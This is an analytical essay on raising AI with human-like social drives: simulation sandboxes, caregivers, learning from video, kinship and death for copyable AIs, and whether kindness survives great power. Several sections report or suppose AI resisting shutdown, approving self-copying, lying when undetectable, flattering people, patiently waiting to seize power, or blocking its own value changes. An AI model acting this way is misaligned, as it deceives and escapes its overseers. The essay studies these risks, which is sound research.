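Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brain-inspired AI, proposes raising AIs together in simulations. He describes the plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), also known as "Love in a Simbox". The simulated world would resemble a fantasy novel, with magic in place of technology, and the AIs would have to cooperate and compete to survive. They would not know they were in a simulation, because they would have no concept of a computer. They would grow up mostly among other AIs, though people playing characters might guide the earliest ones.

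Their first drive would be empowerment, which is roughly a reward for having more influence over what happens next. A toddler who learns to open doors gains empowerment because they can reach more rooms. Cannell thinks a capable learner needs some drive like this early on, when other rewards are rare. But empowerment is selfish, so he would gradually replace it with a reward for empowering others.

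A simple model of this transition gives the AI's own empowerment a weight of 1 − w and other people's a weight of w, and raises w from 0 to 1 as the AI grows up. Suppose keeping a key adds 3 units to the AI's empowerment and none to anyone else's, while sharing it adds 1 to the AI's and 4 to other people's. The AI keeps the key until w passes one third, then shares it. If it understands the schedule before that point, it has a reason to stop w from rising. Cannell admits that the transition is tricky to balance. He expects measures of altruism to fluctuate during it, and notes that even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children.

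Designers also have to connect the reward to the AI's learned concept of what others want, which is the grounding problem again. Cannell would train some early AIs, use inspection tools to locate the relevant circuits, and reuse those circuits in later AIs.

Panels of human judges would score how the AIs treated one another. The AIs would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the hardest test, one AI would gain magical power over its world. It could either die to resurrect and empower all the others, or keep its power for ever to their detriment. Cannell wants to avoid simulated religions that promise a reward for good behaviour, because an AI that believed in one might be kind only to earn the reward.

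The judges learn mainly about an AI design. In the simplest version of the plan, developers would train that design again outside the simulation, so the AI they released would have had a different upbringing from the ones that passed. Cannell considers the training environment the most important influence on what a mind becomes, so a good result in the simulation may be weak evidence about the AI trained outside it. Developers could instead release an AI that had passed, but it would have to adjust to real people, real technology and the knowledge that its life had been a test.

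Empowering people is also an imperfect substitute for caring about what they want. One critic objected that the easiest way to empower people might be to change them drastically, including their goals. A defender replied that an AI would find it easier to make itself more capable and use its abilities on people's behalf.

Nobody has run Cannell's full plan. The simplest version he describes, a text adventure game run by a language model, is already feasible. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) put 25 characters, all run by a language model, in a simulated town. The characters made friends and organised a Valentine's Day party. Their personalities came from short written descriptions, so the experiment did not test upbringing.

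### Learning by watching

Byrnes proposes an AI with sympathy and approval rewards that would get most of its social experience from videos, with human caregivers playing a small part. People would label the characters who deserve admiration, and developers would adjust how much the AI liked each person it watched so that it took after the people they had chosen. Byrnes has not built any of this and isn't sure it would work.

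He relies partly on the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most societies rarely teach children directly. Children learn mainly by watching and joining in, and the instruction they get is mostly about managing their behaviour. If that is right, Western parents overestimate how much depends on explicit lessons.

An experiment with babies suggests that there are limits to what children can learn by watching. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American babies over 12 sessions. The babies learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't separate. Other babies who saw the same speakers on a screen learned nothing measurable. Deaf adults who had grown up without a full language had also watched people interact for decades without coming to understand that people can hold false beliefs. The children Lancy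 describes, by contrast, watch people who may at any moment hand them a tool or tell them to move.

These results are weaker evidence against Byrnes's plan than they seem. Machines already learn speech sounds from recordings, and the babies may have failed because a screen didn't hold their attention in the right way. An AI's ability to learn from videos would depend on what its reward function made it attend to. The bigger difficulty is that labelling a person as admirable doesn't specify what about them the AI should admire. An AI that watched a brave and honest doctor might learn to value honesty, confidence, or white coats.

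### Gopnik's caregivers and Hinton's mothers

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that parents already face a version of the alignment problem, because they create intelligent, independent beings and try to pass on their values. Good caregivers also give children a protected place to experiment, and accept that the children may revise or reject what they were taught. Gopnik thinks a truly intelligent AI would need the same freedom, because a changing world calls for new goals. An AI raised this way might therefore not keep the values it was given.

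Gopnik has also said that people love children because they care for them, rather than the other way around, a remark she was asked to explain in an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025). If she is right, people who raised an AI would probably come to love it, as Kismet's visitors began to treat it like a baby. That might make them better caregivers, but it might also make them worse at judging whether the AI was safe.

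Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, proposes giving AI the role of parent instead of child. At a conference in August 2025 he called for AI with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain control, and he knows of only one case where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He added that most such AIs wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

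Turing, Jilk and Cannell all treat the AI as a child and hope that it grows up well. Hinton's AI would need a parental drive, which is a different part of the human inheritance. Hinton doesn't know how to create one, according to *Entrepreneur*. Neuroscientists know something about this drive in mice. Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014), in Dulac's laboratory, took male mice that would normally attack pups and activated a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. The mice groomed the pups instead. Such circuits would be a more definite starting point than Byrnes's hypothetical circuit for sympathy and approval.

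Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, notes that caring for children often means refusing their requests and physically stopping them, and he asks what reward function that behaviour would follow. Most parents stop treating their children this way as the children grow up, but a superintelligence that cared for people as parents do might never stop, because adults might always seem as incapable to it as toddlers. Maternal care is also selective and conditional. Mothers favour their own children over other people's, and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has documented how often mothers in desperate circumstances abandoned newborns.

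### What machines have learned from a child's experience

Researchers have begun to train models on what children see and hear. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of his waking hours. Their model learned to match images from the video with the words spoken at the time. It then chose the right picture out of four for a word such as "ball" about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

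In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the early teens. Large models train on trillions. In the first year, the best entry beat some of those large models on the competition's tests, most of which covered grammar and understanding. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy material before hard, which mostly didn't help.

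Some experiments add a simulated teacher. Ziqiao Ma and colleagues (2024) had a small model try to use words while a larger model demonstrated better sentences. The small model learned words faster with both its own attempts and the demonstrations. Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model rate stories that a student model wrote. A million words of this practice improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary text prediction.

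These are all gains in skill, and they make it more plausible that an AI could learn the concepts its social rewards need from a childhood's worth of data. But the words in Vong's test were mostly names of everyday things, which are very different from a concept like "my friend is hurt". A head camera also records what a child saw but not how hungry, frightened or comforted the child felt, so a model trained on the footage gets part of the child's upbringing and none of the rewards.

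None of these teachers gave the learner a social drive or tested how it treated anyone. To learn about values, researchers could raise several copies of an agent with different caregivers, then put the copies in an unfamiliar situation where helping someone requires giving something up. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### A week of childhood and months of conversation

Turing noted in 1950 that parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated the extra speed as a margin for inefficiency, and assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Byrnes, by contrast, expects a brain-like AGI to run about 1,000 times faster than a person. Chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so an AI could be 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing things in parallel and still think 1,000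 times faster.

At 1,000 times human speed, an AI could go through twenty years of experience in 7.3 days. But caregivers still talk at human speed, so if the AI needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, about 41 minutes a day over a twenty-year childhood, that part would still take 5,000 hours. Byrnes also expects developers to need many attempts before they get an AI right.

| Live conversation | Time for one childhood | Time for ten childhoods in a row |
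|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 days | 73 days |
| 5,000 hours with one copy | 208 days | 5.7 years |
| 5,000 hours shared among ten copies | 21 days | 208 days |

The main drawback is the time it takes, not the money, since 5,000 hours of a caregiver's work at $50 an hour come to $250,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes assumes that other groups could build a brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and quite possibly within months. A team that spent 208 days on each childhood could lose its whole lead. Teams that decided conversation was unnecessary would finish first even if they were wrong, which would give every team a motive to believe it.

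Developers could remove most of the delay by having ten copies of the AI talk to ten people at once, then merging what the copies learned. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI almost as much as having the same conversations in sequence, especially if they covered different topics. That seems reasonable for facts, but a bond with a caregiver may be different because it depends on a shared history, and each copy would have only 500 hours with its own caregiver.

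The speed gap would also make conversation strange. If an AI kept running at full speed while it talked, a two-second pause would feel to it like 33 minutes. It might learn that help takes what feels like hours to arrive, whereas a baby learns that somebody comes when it cries. Developers could slow the AI down whenever it talked to people, but it would still spend most of its life running so fast that people seemed hardly to move.

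Cannell doubts that the gap will be so large. He thinks memory access will limit AIs on current kinds of hardware, so a cluster of 1,000 chips might run hundreds of AIs at around human speed but would struggle to run one AI 1,000 times faster. If 100 copies at human speed lived in separate worlds and pooled what they learned, they could gather twenty years of experience in about 73 days. Each copy could easily fit the 50 hours of live conversation it would need into that time. The competitive pressure to drop human caregivers therefore depends on which hardware forecast is right.

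### Simulated caregivers

Software caregivers could respond at the AI's speed, so a full childhood of conversation would again take about a week. They would never lose their temper or fall ill. But whoever writes them must already know how good caregivers respond. The Bucharest study didn't show which parts of family life are essential, so a programmer would have to guess.

Even parents set up rewards that their own children exploit. Christian describes an economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found her force-feeding the boy water. A cognitive scientist praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. Both fathers could see what had happened and respond, but a simulated parent with a fixed rule would keep giving the reward. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed would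 also have plenty of time to find ways to exploit the rule.

Developers could use a language model as the parent instead of writing rules. The model was trained on a great deal of writing about parenting and would notice many tricks. But it would be imitating good caregivers as people describe them, and much of what they do, such as telling a tired cry from an angry one, is hard to put into words. An AI that grew up with software parents might also become attached to software, and could then sympathize more readily with other AIs than with the people it later met.

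A mixture of simulated and human caregivers might work better. If simulated caregivers handled nine-tenths of the conversation, the remaining 500 hours with people would take 21 days without any need for copies. The people could also check whether the AI behaved differently with them. But the AI might learn to tell people from simulated caregivers and be considerate only to the people, who could report a problem.

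Simulated caregivers may at first be more useful for research than for raising an AI intended for release. Researchers can't ethically deprive a child of affection while still providing conversation and play, but they could do this to simple agents with humanlike social rewards and see which kinds of deprivation make the agents callous. The findings would apply to people, or to a more advanced AI, only to the extent that their rewards resembled the agents' rewards. If the agents were sophisticated enough to suffer, the experiment would raise some of the same ethical objections as depriving a child.

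## Death, kinship and time for an AI that can be copied

Some human drives are suited to a person with one body, a family and a limited life. An AI with the same drives might run as a thousand copies, stop for a year in the middle of a sentence, and never grow old. The drives would still respond to something in its life, but perhaps not to the same things as in ours.

### Whom an AI would treat as family

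In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. It does so when

r × b > c

Here b is the number of offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper loses. Relatedness, r, runs from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical twins. Suppose the helper loses 1 offspring and the relative gains 3.

| Who gets the help | r | r × b | Does selection favour helping? |
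|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Cousin | 0.125 | 0.375 | No |
| Exact copy | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Selection favours helping an exact copy whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. This might seem to imply that an AI with human family feeling would be devoted to its copies.

But people can't sense how many genes they share with someone, so they rely on cues. The Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who grow up together seldom find each other attractive as adults, whether or not they are related. Many studies support this, according to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011). *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* cites evidence from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these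 couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) identified two cues people use to tell who their siblings are. An older child sees their mother caring for a newborn, while a younger child, who can't have seen this, seems to rely on how many years the two have lived together. These cues predicted how much people did for a sibling and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness. It also cites experiments in which people treated someone better if the person's face resembled their own. But in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study, years of living with a sibling of the other sex did not have the expected effect.

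Suppose developers copy an AI that grew up with a caregiver called Nadia. Both copies remember living with Nadia, but they have never lived with each other. Under the living-together cue, both would treat Nadia as family and each other as strangers, even though their relatedness is 1. The newborn cue would not mark the copies as kin either, because a copy starts as an adult, though it might respond to a newer model if the AI watched Nadia patiently training one. Only resemblance would mark the copies as kin, and it might also mark every other model that writes in the same style. An AI that learned alone from recordings might have no family, or might feel related to the people in them.

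The AI would know that the other program was its copy, but the cue worked on the Taiwanese couples even though they knew they weren't related.

An AI has no genes to spread, so its designers can decide what its kin drive responds to, and they could make it respond to people. Any such drive still favours some over others, and copying makes this worse. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", software emulations of particular human brains that keep human drives. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and to need strong rules against clan nepotism.

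Even an AI that didn't favour its copies could sacrifice people for them because there are so many copies. An AI that gave every copy and every person equal weight would take 5 units of welfare from one person to give 0.01 units to each of 1,000 copies, because the copies would gain 10 units in total.

### Whether fear of death holds up human values

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon put forward in 1986, holds that people need defences against the knowledge that they will die, which would otherwise overwhelm them. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, list a shared culture, close relationships and self-esteem as three defences the theory proposes. If the theory is right, an AI that didn't expect to die would lack one reason people have for valuing all three.

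In the usual test, some volunteers write about their own death and others write about something like watching television. After a distraction, they all read essays for and against their country. In the early studies, Americans who had written about death took the pro-American side more strongly. A review of 277 experiments found that reminders of death had a moderate average effect (r = 0.35).

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, reports a much larger test by 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories designed their own version of a 1994 study from the published description. The rest used a procedure the organisers had developed with several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

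Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had not followed its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition. When they counted only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 different rules for whom to include, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. The evidence went against the effect under 43 of the rules, and favoured it by less than two to one under the other two. With 2,211 participants included, the data favoured the absence of an effect by about ten to one. The objectors' rules left between 225 and 699 people, too few to establish whether there was an effect.

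The timing may also have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study then. But tests at other times have also failed. Treger and colleagues report five failures, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more, in Norway and the United States. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that combined reminders of death with reminders of a social norm. The published results gave an effect of 0.34, but corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15.

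One part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found in 22 laboratories that writing about death does bring death to mind. For example, it makes people more likely to complete "COFF_ _" as "coffin". The effect was stronger without a delay, although many of the theory's supporters expect a delay to strengthen it. Supporters still defend the wider theory. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that going along with others reduced worry about death soon after a reminder of a crisis.

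All these experiments test what a few minutes of thinking about death does to someone who has known about it since childhood. They can't show how that person would have turned out without that knowledge. So the theory's largest claim could still be true, but its best-known evidence now gives designers little reason to think an AI must fear death to love anyone.

### What counts as dying for a copy

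When a person dies, they lose their body, memories, relationships and plans all at once. An AI that can be copied can lose some of these and keep others. Suppose developers save an AI every midnight and delete the running copy at noon. If they restart it from the saved version, it loses twelve hours of memories. If they had last saved it ten years earlier, and it had spent those years with a family, deletion would destroy all its memories of that family.

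The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, such as memories and character. In his best-known case, a machine destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that the person dies. Deleting one of several copies is a harder case, because the others have had different experiences since the copying and none of them continues from the deleted copy's last moment. Hanson still expects ems (emulated human brains) to get used to such deletions. They would make a copy for a short task, end it when the task was done, and think of the episode as something they had chosen not to remember.

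If Turner is right that genes can't locate a learned concept of death, an AI would have to learn what counts as its own end. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether teaching a model what "I" refers to changes what it will accept. They trained five language models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five meanings of "I". One meaning was the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and another was the particular program now running. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or values. The researchers then proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement.

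| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| This running program | 11% | 5% |

So a model's resistance to deletion can depend on what it counts as itself. A developer could try to make an AI accept being switched off by teaching it that it lives on in its copies, but the models that learned this were also more likely to approve of spreading. They approved making an extra copy of themselves, which would not improve performance, 42–53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models. Some models also had to choose how to set up a more capable successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it as their own continuation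 43–48% of the time. The untrained models did so 4% of the time and otherwise had it follow the operator.

The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and they had no tools and could not have copied themselves. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The results don't show that an AI would act this way, but they suggest that developers should decide what an AI means by "I". According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to pursue self-preservation for its own sake but don't define the self. Anthropic's describe Claude as a character that a neural network produces, but don't specify how the two are related.

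### Copies as one organism

Shulman argues that competition would favour minds that don't object to deletion. An employer could save the state of a worker at its most alert, run a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. He thinks this could increase output severalfold. Groups of copies willing to work this way, which he calls superorganisms, would outbid more self-concerned minds for computing power. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk from the same year, he compared such groups to social insects and applied the argument to other intelligent programs as well as to emulations.

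Loyalty between copies can develop even if the original AI cares only about its own future selves. Suppose A is about to split into B and C. If A cares about both equally, it will want them to care about each other, and it may train itself before the split so that they do.

Minds like these would be hard to deter, even though they would be easy to switch off. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. If the inhabitants were ordinary people, each would face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace from saved versions once it had captured enough hardware. Shulman also sees a benefit in such minds, because thoroughly tested copies could police a dangerous technology, and regularly replacing them from the same saved version would stop their values from drifting.

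In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, it may be impossible to merge them again, and their values may change along with their skills. Resetting them all to one version would prevent this but erase what they had learned. He adds that contracts could secure most of the gains of shared values, since a copy could agree before it existed to the terms on which it would end.

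Hanson's reply is persuasive for copies that live apart for years, but less so for copies that run for an hour, because they have little time to diverge. Most current AI systems work in short sessions like these.

### Time without ageing

People's goals also depend on how much time they think they have. Carstensen (2021), in *Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, argues that when an ending approaches, people care less about exploring and more about what is emotionally meaningful. The ending can come from old age, a serious illness or a move to another place.

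In experiments by Carstensen's laboratory, people chose whether to spend free time with someone close to them, a writer whose book they had read, or a new acquaintance. Older people usually chose the person they were close to. Younger people did too if they imagined they were about to move far away, and older people lost the preference if they imagined a medical advance that would give them 20 more years. *Taking time seriously* (1999), by Carstensen and two colleagues, concludes that a sense of limited time changes social goals at any age.

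If the same drives worked this way in an AI that did not age, it might prefer new acquaintances to old friends for centuries. But its preferences would also depend on what it took itself to be. An AI that identified with the running program would expect to end when its session did, so it might care a great deal about the person it was talking to and very little about next year.

Hanson expects most ems to have lived for 50 years or more, and to have the stronger attachments, greater trust and lower crime rates of older people. If Carstensen is right, some of those traits come from having little time left rather than from having lived a long time, so an old em with centuries ahead of it might behave more like a young adult. But Hanson also thinks that minds become inflexible with experience and have to retire after a few centuries, so his ems would eventually face an ending.

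A lower risk of death also makes waiting for a reward more worthwhile. Suppose the only reason to discount a reward is the chance of not living to receive it. A reward of 100 in 50 years is then worth about 36 today if the risk of death is 2% each year, and about 95 if it is 0.1%.

Patience of this kind can make an agent more trustworthy. Suppose an agent gains 10 now by cheating a partner but loses 1 every year afterwards from lost cooperation. An agent with a 20% yearly risk of death expects to lose only 4, so it cheats, whereas one with a 2% risk expects to lose 49 and doesn't. The same patience would let an AI that wanted to seize power behave well for decades until it had a good opportunity.

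Pausing raises a question that no human faces, which is whether to discount rewards over calendar time or over the time the AI experiences. Suppose an AI discounts rewards by 5% for each year it experiences, and expects a reward of 100 in a week. If it runs at 1,000 times human speed, the week feels like 19 years, so the reward is worth only 37 at the start. If it pauses until the reward arrives, the reward is worth the full 100. This AI would seem very impatient while it was running, but it could switch itself off and wait a century for a reward without discounting it.

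### Whether designers can leave these drives out

The simplest proposal is to leave out innate rewards tied to death, kinship and time. An AI has no need to favour its relatives, and nobody wants it to panic at the thought of being switched off. Byrnes would keep only the circuits behind sympathy and approval, and sees no use for those behind love or loneliness.

Leaving out the fear of death would not remove every reason to avoid deletion. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, pointed out in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't pursue the goal otherwise. This motive is more flexible than fear, because it gives the AI no reason to object to deletion if a copy can finish the job. That fits Hao and Ho's finding that goal-identified models accepted an identical replacement in 95% of answers.

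The case for keeping the drives is partly philosophical. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably dull, because a person with a settled character would eventually run out of reasons to go on. Samuel Scheffler (2013) holds that people could hardly value things as they do if their time weren't scarce. But he also asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan and that everyone else will die 30 days after they do. He expects that many of their projects would then seem pointless. If he is right, people's sense of meaning also depends heavily on others outliving them, and an AI could care about others' survival without being mortal itself.

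The evidence favours basing an AI's sense of kinship on shared life rather than genetic relatedness. People become attached to adopted children and step-siblings, and Gopnik thinks that people come to love a child by caring for it. Designers shouldn't assume that an AI would form such bonds without spending time with anyone in particular.

The strongest reason to keep some fear of death in an AI is that, on Byrnes's account, people sense others' fear through their own. An AI that had never dreaded anything might be unmoved by a patient afraid of dying, unless its designers had labelled its concept of fear.

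Competition may determine which human drives an AI has before designers do. At Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why anyone would fill Hanson's world with copies of ordinary people instead of humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve their employers without complaint. Hanson expects ems to keep most human capacities, because brains are too complex to redesign, but to have weaker inclinations toward things like art, sex and parenting. An AI that engineers build from parts is less protected from this pressure than an em, because it has no drive for affection unless someone pays to add one.

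## Whether human-like motives would last under great power and self-modification

Suppose a team builds an AI that cares about people much as a decent person does. The AI then becomes far more powerful than anyone it deals with and learns to rewrite its own code. No decent person has ever been in that position, so the AI's earlier good behaviour might be a poor guide to what it does next.

### Soares's argument that kindness is an accident

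In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues against the hopeful view that a young mind growing up among others will quite often come to care about them if it does better by treating them well. Supporters of this view point out that sociopathy has not spread through the whole human population. They say people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so real concern is an advantage.

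Soares replies that kindness was only one way to get its benefits. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because kind people found allies and earned trust more easily. A creature could also earn trust through a long record of honesty, by having thoughts that others can read, or by merging with its allies.

Even if an AI did adopt some of its partners' goals, it could still differ from humans in details such as how long its patience lasts and which kinds of cheating it minds. In humans, these details depend on our ancestors' lives and on brains made of slow neurons with little energy to spare. Soares expects that they would turn out differently in a very different mind, and that the result might not be what we would call nice. For example, people know to watch for the corrupting effect of power, but a slightly different sort of power might corrupt an AI without anyone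 knowing to watch for it.

He also thinks people plausibly use the same machinery to understand themselves and others, which makes it easy for imagining another person's pain to hurt. An AI might have no single thing that corresponds to pain, and might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. The simulated monkeys could learn to read each other's hunger only because they were built alike.

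Finally, he argues that an AI will try to resolve any conflicts it notices among its desires, and that small differences in its method could change the outcome completely. Suppose it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. It might conclude that it should care about distant people too, or that its kindness is a quirk it would be better off without. Soares compares this to someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. With enough thought, that person may side with the doubt, although the pleasure was much stronger at first. An AI could side with a slight doubt about its kindness in the same way.

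### Copying a product without its history

One reader who had reviewed most of the shard theory essays agreed that rerunning evolution to get kindness would be doomed, but thought it unnecessary. The reader argued that our ancestors' history affects us now only through the design of our brains, so engineers who understood that design could ignore the history. Byrnes replied similarly.

This seems a good answer to the point about other ways of earning trust, which is mainly a problem for plans to let AIs evolve or learn kindness by dealing with one another. It helps less with the details, because engineers who understood only a fifth of the relevant circuitry, which Byrnes thinks is realistic, would have to guess at much of what Soares lists. The reviewer accepted that empathy might depend on a particular design choice, and regarded that as a requirement for engineers to meet.

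The reviewer argued that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid any change it can see would remove its altruism. Byrnes gave the similar example of a peace campaigner who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. An AI that did this would also protect any flaws it approved of. The risk of losing altruism is greatest earlier, when an AI has kind impulses but hasn't yet formed a view of them. The reviewer conceded that it is probably not easy to instill a value firmly enough that the AI will protect it, and Byrnes strongly agreed that things could go wrong here.

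### Honesty when nobody can catch a lie

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. One of the pessimist's examples is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because that could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably expose, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the desire for approval keeps people cooperative only while they are strong enough to catch and shame one another.

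Suppose an AI gains 10 units of reward from a lie and loses 100 in shame if it gets caught. A second AI also loses 15 in pride whenever it lies, caught or not.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected reward for lying, if the AI fears only exposure | Expected reward for lying, if it also has pride |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −25 |
| 5% | 5 | −10 |
| 0.01% | 9.99 | −5.01 |

For a gain of 10, the AI that fears only exposure starts lying once the chance of getting caught drops below 10%, while the proud AI never lies. But power also increases the gain from lying, and the proud AI would tell a lie worth 16 whenever the chance of exposure was below 1%.

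The optimist thinks Byrnes has misread his own motive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, though he knows they will think less of him. On the optimist's reading, he fears failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both. Byrnes adds that an AI that was merely afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan and then crush everyone.

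The pessimist answers that pride may need to be renewed by real approval, since people's behavior deteriorates when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. Byrnes's theory suggests that imagined approval feels good partly because real approval has followed similar acts in the past, so the good feeling might fade if an AI kept learning and real approval never came. The optimist hopes that engineers could find whatever setting makes people need this renewal and change it in the AI.

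A powerful AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into giving it, or even alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can now. Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve this, because an AI that wants people to be pleased with its answer today will tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the end has a reason to control what they become. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's pride develops in the right way. He hopes that pride would grow from the AI's own delight in understanding things.

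One reader proposed instead making an AI so averse to risk that it would take a modest guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an imaginary case in which a rival AI is about to destroy everyone. The cautious AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of stopping the rival and ruling the world. It can give pleasing but useless advice, which earns it $500 before the rival arrives. Or it can give honest advice, which earns the $500 and stops the rival only if people accept it. If people would accept honest advice less than half the time, rebelling is better for the AI than honesty, however cautious it is. Extra caution might make it prefer the certain $500, but it would get that money by flattering people. The reader still thought that a cautious AI would settle for reducing the danger and would not need to take over to end it.

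### How a desired outcome could wear down virtue

Sympathy makes an AI want a result, such as happy people, while pride limits how it pursues that result. The pessimist fears that the desire for the result will slowly override those limits. An AI that respected social norms but wanted everyone to be blissful might change the norms little by little, without intending to.

Suppose people will tolerate spending one percentage point more of their waking lives in drugged bliss than they are used to. An AI could then raise the share by one point a year without people at the time objecting, and after a century people would spend their whole waking lives that way.

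The optimist replies that an AI guided by its sense of virtue can also look ahead, so it would notice the pattern and object to it. Human culture has drifted because nobody was in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan. The pessimist finds this inconsistent, since virtues were supposed to be safe because they don't aim at outcomes, and the optimist now relies on them to protect one. The optimist answers that an AI could see its life as a story in which it treats people well now and also helps bring about a good future. The pessimist responds that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and nothing guarantees that the AI will give the future enough weight.

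Byrnes thinks the problem is solvable in principle but could well defeat the plan in practice. The human example is only partly reassuring. Most people wouldn't force others into a pleasure machine, but the pessimist suspects that humanity may be drifting toward something similar in the long run.

In the example of drugged bliss, the AI could detect the drift by comparing every plan with the standards people had at the start. But it would also block changes people were right to make. An AI built in Britain in 1750 to uphold the public's standards might have protected the slave trade.

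### Two dilemmas about change

AI designers face what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. If they don't lock in any values, not even that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking values in prevents moral growth, and the AI may break when the world changes.

His other dilemma is the earlier problem of over- and under-sculpting, applied to gut reactions, the immediate sense that something is good or bad. Suppose human raters train an AI's gut reaction to lying by labeling its statements as honest or dishonest. As the AI's science moves beyond theirs, the raters start to label anything that sounds plausible as honest. If the AI keeps learning from them, it learns to sound plausible. If it stops, it still reacts only to false statements, and it may feel nothing when it later finds a way to mislead people by choosing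 which true things they see.

Byrnes used to reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject the next because of the other side. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable problems that human societies would face even if AGI were impossible. He would delay some of the trouble by having the AI advise people about new technologies before anyone builds them. But he concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could disrupt an AI's concepts even without new technology.

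He has also changed his mind about what a pause in learning can achieve. He had linked people's kindness to such a pause in his example of distant aliens, whom most people would refuse to kill for a cup of bubble tea. He now thinks a pause by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. To care about the aliens, an AI would need a reward that responds to the belief that they are happy.

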